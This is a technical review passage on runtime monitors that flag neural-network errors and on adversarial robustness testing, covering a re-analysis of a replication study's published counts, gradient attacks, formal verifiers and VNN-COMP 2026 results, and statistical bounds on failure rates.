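This does not show that reading the inner layers is better than reading softmax, because none of the three competing methods was a plain softmax threshold. Xiao and colleagues reject softmax because it is overconfident. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, 75% of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.7. But an overconfident score can still rank right answers above wrong ones, as softmax did on CIFAR-10 for Hendrycks and Gimpel. Outperforming ConfidNet does not show an advantage over softmax either, since ConfidNet did worse than softmax on the wildlife photographs that Jaeger and colleagues tested.

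### DeepInfer

DeepInfer analyses a network's weights, so it doesn't need to record activations. It uses an idea from program verification, the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a required output. DeepInfer calculates this condition backwards from the output, one layer at a time.

Here is a constructed example with one input x, one inner neuron h and one output y:

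h = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = 0.5h + 0.2

Suppose the output has to be at least 0.95. Then 0.5h + 0.2 ≥ 0.95, which means h ≥ 1.5. This requires 2x − 1 ≥ 1.5, so x ≥ 1.25. An input of 1.3 meets this precondition and an input of 1.0 violates it.

Real networks have many inputs, and many combinations of values can produce the same output. DeepInfer therefore works with a simplified model of the network, and its results depend on how precise the simplification is. It derives conditions for each input feature, such as a patient's age, measures how often inputs in the validation data violate them on average, and uses these averages as thresholds. In deployment, DeepInfer checks a new input against the conditions, compares the violations with the thresholds, and labels the network's answer correct, incorrect or uncertain.

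DeepInfer's thresholds can matter as much as its conditions. Pinconschi and colleagues reran DeepInfer on its developers' data. For PD1, a diabetes network, DeepInfer checked 8 features for each of 153 patients, and the data violated the conditions in 192 of the 1,224 checks. DeepInfer labelled 43 of the network's answers incorrect and 2 uncertain. For BM9, a bank network, customers' data violated the conditions in 17,090 of 59,248 checks, but DeepInfer labelled every answer correct.

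DeepInfer was designed to depend less on training data than SelfChecker does, although it still needs validation data for its thresholds. Its main assumption is that an output in the required range is correct. An exact precondition could guarantee that the output is in that range, but not that it is correct. If a network gives a wrong answer with an output of 0.98, the input still meets the precondition.

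### Prophecy and box monitors

Prophecy extracts rules of the form "if these neurons have these values, the output has this property". Its earlier uses included proving properties of networks and repairing them. Pinconschi and colleagues were the first to use it as a monitor. Two of them, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, had helped create it.

As a monitor, Prophecy learns from examples that the network classified correctly and examples that it got wrong. For each layer it examines, it builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about neuron values that ends in "right" or "wrong". For example, a tree might label an answer "wrong" if neuron 4 is above 0.7 and neuron 9 is at most 0.1. In deployment, each tree labels the network's new answer, and Prophecy reports the majority label, or "uncertain" if there is a tie.

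Prophecy assumes that errors leave recurring patterns in the neuron values, and that the training data contain enough errors for its decision trees to find those patterns. The second assumption often fails for accurate networks because they make few errors on their training data. ConfidNet has the same weakness.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) uses the same two groups of examples but draws boxes instead of growing trees. A box records the lowest and highest value of each neuron over a set of examples. Suppose that, on five examples, one neuron takes the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and another takes 0.5, 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. A single box around all five examples spans 0.1 to 1.0 on the first neuron and 0.2 to 1.0 on the second, and most of it is empty. Two smaller boxes, one around the first three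 examples and one around the last two, touch only 7 of the 25 cells in a grid laid over the large box.

The monitor accepts an answer if the activations fall only in boxes built from right answers, returns "uncertain" if they also fall in boxes built from wrong answers, and rejects the answer in all other cases. Many uncertain verdicts mean that either the boxes are too coarse or the network does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones at that layer. The monitor rejects any input that falls outside every box, whereas Prophecy's trees must place every input under a "right" or "wrong" rule, however unusual the input is.

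### What Pinconschi and colleagues could reproduce

The replication used 29 small networks for tabular data that DeepInfer's developers had released. All of them choose between two classes. Twelve classify bank customers, nine classify credit applicants, four deal with house prices and four with diabetes. SelfChecker's developers had released one image network, the CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassifies 1,955 of its test images.

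SelfChecker's published results on that network were reproducible with only minor differences, but DeepInfer's were only partly reproducible. DeepInfer's counts of "correct" and "incorrect" labels matched the published ones for the diabetes and house-price networks but not for the bank and credit networks. Some of its scripts left out a branch of the code or read precomputed values from a file. The release also had two bank networks swapped between folders. Pinconschi and colleagues gave up trying to reproduce DeepInfer's second table of results, whose columns for right and wrong answers seemed to be reversed.

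Reproducing such counts exactly does little to show how good a monitor is. For the diabetes network PD2, the replication matched the published finding that DeepInfer labelled all 153 of the network's answers as correct, but 54 of those answers were wrong.

Two of the tools failed on the other's type of data:

- **SelfChecker** stopped with an error on the tabular networks, because its density estimate requires inverting a matrix that had no inverse. Pinconschi and colleagues changed the estimate so that an inverse always exists.
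- **DeepInfer** could not process images or networks with softmax layers. They made it start from an inner layer instead of the input and skip the layers that it could not handle. On CIFAR-10, they were therefore testing a variant of DeepInfer that derives no conditions on the image itself.
- **Prophecy** ran on both without changes. Its results varied from run to run, so they fixed its random settings.

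The tools also differ in speed and memory use. On CIFAR-10, SelfChecker took 32 minutes to prepare and over 22 minutes to assess the 10,000 test images, with peak memory use of about 40 gigabytes. Prophecy took two minutes to prepare and 26 seconds to assess the images, and needed about 4 gigabytes. DeepInfer took under a minute to prepare but used about 28 gigabytes. On the tabular networks, all three took a few seconds.

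Pinconschi and colleagues report average Matthews correlation coefficients on the 29 tabular networks of 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy. On CIFAR-10, the published scores are 0.688 for SelfChecker, 0.626 for DeepInfer and 0.062 for Prophecy. They conclude that DeepInfer is best on average and about as good as SelfChecker on images.

### Do the published counts add up?

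Pinconschi and colleagues do not report the following check, which is new arithmetic on their published counts. They define a wrong answer by the network as a true positive if the monitor raises an alarm and a false negative if it doesn't, so the two counts must add up to the network's total number of errors. For the CIFAR-10 network, that total should be 1,955 for every monitor.

SelfChecker's counts add up to 1,955, but DeepInfer's add up to 4,401 and Prophecy's to 1,860. For DeepInfer and Prophecy, the true positives and true negatives add up to 8,045, the number of answers the network got right. The same thing happens with both monitors on all 29 tabular networks. True positives plus true negatives are the monitor's correct decisions, so if the tables were right, in all 60 cases the monitor would have been correct exactly as often as the network it was checking.

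A simple scoring mistake would explain this. Every total would come out as published if the code counted alarms on right answers as true positives and alarms on wrong answers as false positives. On CIFAR-10, no other arrangement of DeepInfer's counts fits. The table lists 5,430 alarms in groups of 3,938 and 1,492. The network made only 1,955 errors, so the larger group cannot be the alarms on wrong answers. The smaller group and the 463 published false negatives add up to exactly 1,955.

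The table below gives the CIFAR-10 results with the two counts swapped in the DeepInfer and Prophecy rows. The last row shows a second run of Prophecy, in which Pinconschi and colleagues gave its decision trees a balanced set of right and wrong answers.

| Monitor | Published MCC | Errors caught | False alarms | Recalculated MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker (no change needed) | 0.688 | 1,244 (64%) | 207 (3%) | 0.69 |
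| DeepInfer, modified for images | 0.626 | 1,492 (76%) | 3,938 (49%) | 0.22 |
| Prophecy | 0.062 | 186 (10%) | 91 (1%) | 0.20 |
| Prophecy, balanced data | 0.497 | 1,423 (73%) | 1,511 (19%) | 0.47 |

DeepInfer's results are no longer close to SelfChecker's. DeepInfer catches more errors, but it also raises alarms on about half of the correct answers. Prophecy with balanced data catches nearly as many errors as DeepInfer and raises far fewer false alarms.

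The tabular results change even more. For the bank network BM1, DeepInfer raised 748 alarms on 1,058 customers. After the exchange, it caught 151 of the network's 202 errors (75%) but also flagged 597 of the 856 right answers (70%). This is hardly better than flagging customers at random, and the MCC falls from 0.592 to 0.04. The averages for each dataset are:

| Networks | DeepInfer, published | DeepInfer, recalculated | Prophecy, published | Prophecy, recalculated |
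|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers (12) | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Credit applicants (9) | 0.34 | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| House prices (4) | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Diabetes (4) | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| All 29 | 0.41 | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

On this evidence, DeepInfer does not detect errors in these networks, and on the credit data it does worse than chance. For the network GC8, it flagged 36 applicants, of whom the network had misclassified 3. Flagging 36 applicants at random would have caught about 12 errors.

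Prophecy's average also falls, but its scores rise on some of the least accurate networks, which were among its worst in the published scores. HP3, a house-price network, is right on only 74 of 146 houses. Prophecy caught 62 of HP3's 72 errors and raised 19 false alarms, so Prophecy's MCC on this network rises from 0.10 to 0.61. This fits the assumption behind Prophecy, since a network that makes many errors gives the decision trees plenty of them to learn from.

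### SelfChecker's tabular scores

SelfChecker's tabular results have a different problem, which swapping two counts cannot fix. For each of the 12 bank networks, the true positives and false negatives add up to 538, and the other two counts add up to 520. But ten of these networks made between 189 and 212 errors, so 538 cannot be their number of errors. It is probably the number of customers in one of the two classes. In the house-price and diabetes tables, the totals also stay constant while the number of errors changes.

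The scoring code therefore seems to have compared SelfChecker's output with the customers' class labels instead of checking whether the network was wrong. If so, the published average of 0.33 does not measure error detection, and the four counts are not enough to work out the correct score.

For 13 networks (all nine credit networks, two bank networks, HP3 and PD2), the number of errors equals the size of a class. This would happen if each network gave every case the same answer. Its errors would then be exactly the members of the other class, and scoring against the labels would give the same result as scoring against the errors. If so, SelfChecker's average MCC on these 13 networks is 0.24, compared with a recalculated 0.25 for Prophecy and −0.11 for DeepInfer. However, a network that always gives the same answer is an odd test for a monitor, because finding its errors means doing the classification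 that the network failed to do.

The tables therefore don't support the published ranking. SelfChecker still leads on CIFAR-10, but only on one network, which SelfChecker's developers supplied. On the tabular networks, Prophecy ranks ahead of DeepInfer, and SelfChecker's rank is unknown.

Pinconschi and colleagues had tried to avoid this sort of confusion by using the MCC, which stays the same when "positive" and "negative" swap meanings. But this holds only if all four counts change places. Swapping only true positives and false positives counts every false alarm as a correct detection and changes the MCC a lot.

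The exchange is an inference from the totals and could be checked against the study's released data. *Artifacts and Results from the TrustDNN Replication Package for ISSTA2024 submission* (2024) contains result files and the logs the tools generated for each network. A software release from July 2024, *trustdnn/issta2024* (2024), lists only a new paper title and an updated link as changes, with no mention of a correction to the scores.

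### Do the monitors catch the same errors?

Pinconschi and colleagues conclude that the three tools have complementary strengths, based on differences in how the tools performed across networks and in the resources they needed to run. But an operator who wants to combine two monitors needs to know whether they catch different errors on the *same* network, which requires a list of the inputs on which each monitor raised an alarm. Pinconschi and colleagues report only totals, and they could not get SelfChecker's code to output its individual alarms.

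In the recalculated totals for CIFAR-10, SelfChecker caught 1,244 of the 1,955 errors and DeepInfer caught 1,492, so they caught between 781 and 1,244 of the same errors. Adding DeepInfer to SelfChecker would therefore catch between 248 and 711 more errors, but it would also add at least 3,731 false alarms, so the combination looks unattractive whatever the true overlap.

For SelfChecker and Prophecy with balanced data, the limits are less informative. The two monitors catch between 712 and 1,244 of the same errors, so adding Prophecy would catch between 179 and 711 more. It would also raise at least 1,304 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the overlap and on how much worse an undetected error is than a false alarm.

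Pinconschi and colleagues also left softmax confidence out of the comparison because earlier work had called it unreliable, but the large failure-prediction studies found it hard to beat. They could have set a softmax threshold for any of these networks that produced the same number of false alarms as SelfChecker. Without that baseline, readers can't tell from the study whether reading the inner layers caught errors that softmax confidence would have missed.

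### Newer monitors

Much of the recent work on monitoring concerns whole systems instead of single answers. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 studies and found that performance and drift (gradual change in the data) receive much more attention than aspects such as fairness. Labels are often missing in deployment, so operators use drift as a proxy for falling accuracy. A drift monitor can warn that a network's inputs have changed, but it does not identify which individual answers are wrong.

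*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) proposes a monitor that checks individual answers. It treats the activations at five points in a ResNet-50 as signals and computes, for each point, the strength of different frequencies, patterns at several scales, and simple statistics such as the variance. A second, smaller network takes the five sets of numbers in order and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong. This network is trained first on ordinary errors, then on rotated, shifted or noisy images, and finally on images altered by an attack.

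On CIFAR-10, the monitor reached an average AUROC of 0.79 over three training runs, compared with 0.505 for softmax. The individual runs scored 0.909, 0.500 (no better than chance) and 0.962, although they differed only in their random starting point. A preliminary test on the smaller ResNet-18 gave an AUROC of 0.519.

The comparison with softmax is also doubtful. An AUROC of 0.505 means that softmax confidence predicted errors barely better than chance, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 0.93 on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.327, so reversing its ranking would have beaten every baseline in the table. These results suggest a fault in how the baselines were run. The monitor's own scores may also be too high because, according to the paper, the errors used to train it and the errors used to test it both came from the validation set.

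Arunan J's explanation, that errors disturb the frequencies of the activations from one layer to the next, also has little support. The average disturbance was 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, a difference so small relative to the spread that this measure alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.54. Removing the frequency features from the monitor raised its AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958.

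A monitor can read many layers and still be bad at finding errors. GRAM, the detector of unfamiliar inputs, reads many layers but found errors no better than chance in tests by Krumpl and colleagues. SelfChecker also reads many layers, and it caught most errors on CIFAR-10 with few false alarms. The results may differ because GRAM measures how unusual the activations are, and a network can misclassify an ordinary image. SelfChecker looks for activations typical of a class other than the one the network chose, which are more direct evidence of a mistake.

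## Robustness to small changes: attack tests and formal proofs

SelfChecker and Prophecy check a network's answers one at a time, as inputs arrive. Attack tests and verifiers examine the network beforehand for one weakness. An attacker can often alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network's answer changes from "cat" to "truck". An attack test searches for such alterations, and a verifier tries to prove that none exist. Both methods address the same property, so if an attack test finds an alteration that a verifier has proved doesn't exist, one of them is wrong.

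### Local robustness

A network f is locally robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of a change, and the radius ε limits it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets every colour value move up or down by up to eight steps.

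A network that labels everything "cat" meets this condition at every input. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly both in their original form and under every allowed change.

This does not cover rotated pictures, or fog and other common corruptions, which usually change pixels by more than the radius allows. Because it is an average, it can also hide classes on which the network is less robust. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy differed by more than 30 percentage points between classes. The definition also assumes that the right answer stays the same throughout the region. If a handwritten mark is almost as much a 4 as a 1, a small change may really turn it into the other digit, and a locally robust network would then wrongly give the same answer as before.

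### Gradient attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss L, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient indicates, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeats this step:

x_new = Π(x_old + η × sign(∇L(x_old, y)))

Here y is the correct answer, η is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the allowed region back to its edge. With a step of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255, a pixel value of 100/255 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stay there. *Auto-ART* (2026), a program for testing robustness, takes 100 such steps by default.

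A successful attack produces a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A failed attack shows only that the network made no error on the images the attack tried. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to 8/255, each can take up to 17 levels, so there can be up to 17^3072 possible images.

A defence can also make an attack fail without making the network robust. Suppose a network rounds every pixel value to a few coarse levels before using it. A tiny change then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even if the network misclassifies nearby inputs. Shah and colleagues recount that Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that many published defences had only obscured their gradients in similar ways. These defences looked robust because their developers had tested them with attacks that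 the defences disabled. An *adaptive* attack avoids this problem because it is designed for the particular defence. For example, it can replace the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient.

AutoAttack, released in 2020, made testing more uniform by combining four attacks and counting an answer as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. The third searches for the smallest change that causes a wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and needs only the network's outputs, so obscured gradients do not stop it. In a large comparison, AutoAttack produced lower robust accuracies than developers had published for almost all the defences.

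RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every entry with AutoAttack. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the best known robust accuracy beside AutoAttack's figure.

### Proof by bounds and branching

A verifier has to deal with every input in the region at once. It does this by calculating limits on what each layer can output. Here is a constructed network with one input x, two hidden neurons and an output m, the margin by which the correct class's logit exceeds its rival's:

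h1 = max(0, x)

h2 = max(0, −x)

m = 1.5 − h1 − h2

The function max(0, ·) is the ReLU, the most common non-linear function in such networks. With an original input of 0 and a radius of 1, x can be anything from −1 to 1. The answer is robust if m stays positive over this range.

Bound propagation works forwards from the input. Both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, so m is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the network is robust. It doesn't prove that an attack can succeed either, because h1 and h2 cannot both be 1, so no input reaches −0.5.

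Branch-and-bound splits the problem and tries again:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then h2 = 0 and h1 is at most 1, so m is at least 0.5.
- If x is between −1 and 0, then h1 = 0 and h2 is at most 1, so m is at least 0.5.

Both bounds are positive, which completes the proof. If the constant were 0.9 instead of 1.5, each half would give a bound of −0.1. The input x = 1 reaches that value, so the verifier could report that input as a counterexample.

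The leading tools start with tighter, straight-line bounds. For x between −1 and 1, h1 never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and h2 never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1 for every x, so m is at least 0.5 and no split is necessary. In larger networks the errors in the lines accumulate from layer to layer, so the verifier has to split as well. Twenty neurons that could each be on or off give up to 1,048,576 combinations, although good bounds usually eliminate large groups of them at once.

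Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known method quickly finds one or rules one out for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that turns 3-SAT puzzles into ReLU networks. These puzzles ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". Each network has one input per variable and can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. In practice, verifiers have a time limit and often return "unknown".

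### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are too large for a verifier, but it changes the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the network chooses that class with probability at least p under the noise, and p is above ½, the smoothed answer stays the same for every ℓ2 change smaller than

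R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a p of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32, and a p of 0.99 gives 0.58.

The exact value of p is unknown, so a program estimates it from, say, 1,000 noisy copies and uses a lower limit that would be valid in 99.9% of such experiments. Even if the network assigns the same class to all 1,000 copies, the limit is only 0.993 and the radius 0.62. The remaining 0.1% is the risk that the sample was misleading, not the chance that an attack succeeds, because no attack within the radius can succeed if the limit is valid. The guarantee does not cover the original network without the noise.

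### How attacks and proofs agree

Since every proof adds an image that certainly counts and every counterexample removes one that certainly does not,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A perfect attack and a perfect verifier would both give a network's true robust accuracy. Kaulen measured how close actual results come to this for six networks he contributed to VNN-COMP 2026. He ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One CIFAR-10 network classified 57.19% of the unaltered images correctly. At radius 8/255, α,β-CROWN proved 35.49% of the images robust and ran out of time on 1.34%, so the network's robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%.

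| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
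| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so these results do not show which network in any pair is more robust. At 2/255, the ordinary CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wide network could still have higher robust accuracy. Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier, and a wider network is harder to verify.

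### How often verifiers are wrong

The ranges are only as reliable as the verifier's proofs. VNN-COMP 2026 is a large test of such proofs, with 13 tools and 3,373 problems in its main track. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and got 0 for "unknown".

For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools contradict each other, the organisers accept the answer of the one that reports a violation only if it supplies a valid counterexample. Otherwise, they rule against it. This is sensible because a counterexample is easy to check, whereas most tools that claim a proof don't output anything another program could use to check it.

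| Tool | Accepted answers | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Of the five tools not in the table, SobolBox had two penalties, CORA had one, and the other three had none. Vibecheck's record is notable because its developers wrote the tool in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

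The penalties overstate how often the verdicts were wrong, because they include correct verdicts with a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate's developer blames a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The results fit this explanation, since Agate received 661 penalties on one language benchmark where other tools found real counterexamples to 662 of the problems. The organisers penalised 180 of the other tools' 24,306 answers, or 0.7%. Ladner and colleagues do not report how many of these were false proofs.

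The best tools agree closely. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, and none received a penalty. But several tools use the same techniques to calculate bounds, and SuperSimple uses a software library from α,β-CROWN's developers, so a flaw in a shared method could cause errors in more than one tool.

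The dispute rule can also let false proofs through, because the organisers accept a reported proof if nobody produces a counterexample, even if no other tool can confirm it. On a benchmark of small Vision Transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, α,β-CROWN for 123 and Vibecheck for 111. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark, ACT proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may have a good method for transformers, but a bug could produce the same score. The designers of the transformer benchmark had filtered out images for which PGD found a counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to expose.

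SobolBox is a more direct example of accepted answers that are not proofs. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if none of those outputs violates it. The organisers accepted 204 of these answers, which the tool's developer calls "high-confidence but unsound".

### Numerical tolerance

Verifiers and networks also round numbers differently, so their results can differ in cases close to the boundary. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property. Suppose the smallest margin in a region is 0.00005. A proof that the margin stays positive is correct, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool's counterexample using the input with that margin would also be counted as correct.

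In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly inside the allowed region. They ran the network on it in a fixed software environment and checked the output without any tolerance. An output that breaks the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed still earns full points, but it no longer causes a penalty for a tool that proved the opposite, so both tools in the example would still score. The new rule protects correct proofs but leaves some contradictions uncounted. It also cannot settle every borderline case, because the organisers' own run rounds its numbers too.

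### Benchmarks with known answers

The 3-SAT benchmark has 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so the correct answers are known. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. All 14 of SuperSimple's penalties came from this benchmark, on puzzles that have solutions.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) trained 26 networks to be wrong at 206 chosen points and right nearly everywhere around them, so that ordinary attacks would miss the errors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used a version in which every problem had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably meant a bug. A tool could avoid such errors on that version by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version included problems both with and without counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of its 60 problems and proved 14 properties. It received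 its only penalty on the remaining problem, which no other tool settled. A false proof is penalized only when somebody has a valid counterexample, so α,β-CROWN probably submitted an invalid counterexample.

The same benchmark shows that a failed attack can be weak evidence of robustness. Its networks were designed to defeat simple attacks, and SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples with PGD, found none of the 45. Across the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, so simple attacks are usually effective.

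Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth in future contests. In the longer term, they want tools to produce checkable proofs.

### Why certified accuracy is so much lower

On CIFAR-10, the highest accuracy under attack on RobustBench at radius 8/255 is 73.71%, from a WideResNet-94-16 with a standard accuracy of 93.68%. The highest on CIFAR-100 is 42.66%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 62.12% for the leading ImageNet network, at the smaller radius of 4/255, and notes that the newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024. Kaulen describes his networks as state of the art for certified robustness, and the better one reaches 35.49% at 8/255.

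Weak proofs explain little of this 38-point gap. Only 1.34% of the images for Kaulen's CNN-7 remain undecided, so even a perfect verifier could not raise its certified accuracy above 36.83%. The gap comes mainly from differences between the networks. The leaderboard's network is much larger, and its developers trained it on attacked images, including 300 million synthetic ones. Kaulen's training method also uses interval bounds like those in the constructed example, which makes the network easier to verify but lowers its accuracy. The CNN-7 correctly classifies 57.19% of unaltered images, a smaller share than the leaderboard's network correctly classifies under attack.

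The 73.71% figure is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and RobustBench gives no certified accuracy as a lower bound. Some evidence suggests that such figures are close to the true values for networks without special defences. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT lowered the top-ranked network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%. But the planted counterexamples show that repeatedly failing to find more errors does not prove that there are none.

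### Do the attack, the norm and the radius change the order?

Changing the attack can change which network ranks first. MeanSparse is an extra step that developers add to a trained network to suppress small departures of its activations from their average. Under AutoAttack, a MeanSparse version of the leading CIFAR-10 network scores 75.28%, compared with 73.71% for the original. Under an attack adapted to the extra step, it scores 73.10% and falls to second place. The same happens on CIFAR-100, where the MeanSparse network's score falls from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original's 42.66%. Bunzel ranks 186 networks by AutoAttack alone and puts a MeanSparse network first in all four of his categories.

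Even shortening a test can matter when comparing the top networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of AutoAttack's four attacks on a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, which is nearly the gap between the top two CIFAR-10 networks. Shifts of this size matter less when the networks' scores are further apart. The ten networks in *Auto-ART* range from 43.21% to 70.69% on the leaderboard, so a two-point correction could not reverse the order of the highest and lowest.

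The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms allow different changes to an image, and at the usual radii neither region contains the other. On a CIFAR-10 image, moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 is an ℓ2 change of 1.74, far outside the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. But that ℓ2 radius allows a single value to move by about 127/255. Robustness at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees ℓ∞ robustness only up to about 2.3/255. Two networks can therefore rank differently under the two norms even if both tests are accurate. *Auto-ART* tests its networks in three norms but uses different attacks for each, so a change in ranking there could come from the norm or from the strength of the attacks.

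The radius can also reverse the ranking of networks. At radius zero, robust accuracy is the same as standard accuracy, and an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 96% beats the leader on RobustBench. At 8/255, attacks can change almost all of an ordinary network's answers. The radius also matters when comparing robust networks, such as Kaulen's. The CNN-7 trained for radius 8/255 has a standard accuracy of 57.19%, and its robust accuracy cannot exceed that at any radius. The CNN-7 trained for 2/255 has a robust accuracy of at least 66.04% at that radius, so it is the better choice for a user who faces only changes that small, even if it does worse at 8/255.

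### Scores that use neither attacks nor proofs

Some researchers estimate robustness directly to avoid both slow proofs and unreliable attacks. CLEVER, from 2018, divides the margin at an input by an estimate of how steeply the margin can fall nearby. In the constructed network, the margin at x = 0 is 1.5 and its slope is never steeper than 1, so the ideal score is 1.5, which is exactly the distance at which the margin reaches zero. For a real network, CLEVER samples gradients at random points near the input and extrapolates from the largest ones to estimate the steepest slope in the region.

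CLEVER only estimates a lower bound, and the estimate can be too high. Ian Goodfellow pointed out in 2018 that obscured gradients make CLEVER overestimate robustness. If the constructed network first rounds x to the nearest tenth, its slope is zero at almost every sampled point, so CLEVER divides 1.5 by zero and returns an infinite distance. The network still fails once x is a little above 1.5. Because obscured gradients mislead both CLEVER and PGD, a high CLEVER score adds little assurance when a gradient attack has failed.

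Shah and colleagues build on a newer measure, the GREAT Score, which reads the network's outputs on generated images. For each image, the score is

√(π/2) × max(p_correct − p_rival, 0)

where the two probabilities come from softmax or a similar function with an adjustable temperature. They present this as a guaranteed lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter the answer. For an ordinary network it cannot be one. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, softmax at a temperature of 1 gives a guaranteed distance of 0.58, while a temperature of 0.1 gives 1.25. Temperature does not change any answer, so the real distance is the same in both cases. A value at a single point says nothing about distance without a limit on how fast the outputs can change. Averaging over noise, as in randomised smoothing, provides such a limit, but an ordinary network has none that the formula could rely on.

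The score can still rank networks. Shah and colleagues report a rank correlation with RobustBench of 0.871 for 17 CIFAR-10 networks and 1.000 for five ImageNet networks. But they chose the temperature at which the score's ranking best matched the ranking by standard accuracy. If the more accurate networks in a group are also the more robust ones, a score tuned this way will match the robustness ranking even if it measures only accuracy. Ruling this out would require including networks that rank differently on accuracy and robustness, such as ordinary networks with high accuracy and almost no robustness.

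## From test results to behaviour in use

A robustness proof covers only a small region around each test image. Anyone who relies on a network also wants to know how often it will fail on the inputs it receives in use. The simplest evidence that it will rarely fail is a long run of tests without a failure.

### What a run of correct answers supports

Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs in use, and testers draw n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that it gets them all right is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 4.9%. Testers who see 300 right answers in a row can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, because a network that bad would pass less than one time in twenty. For rare failures the bound is

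p ≤ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one of n tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so 300 tests with one wrong answer only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1.6%.

The same statistical model works for networks that fail often. Pinconschi and colleagues compared monitors on a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 1,955 of 10,000 test images, so its error rate on images from the same source is at most about 20.2%, again at 95% confidence.

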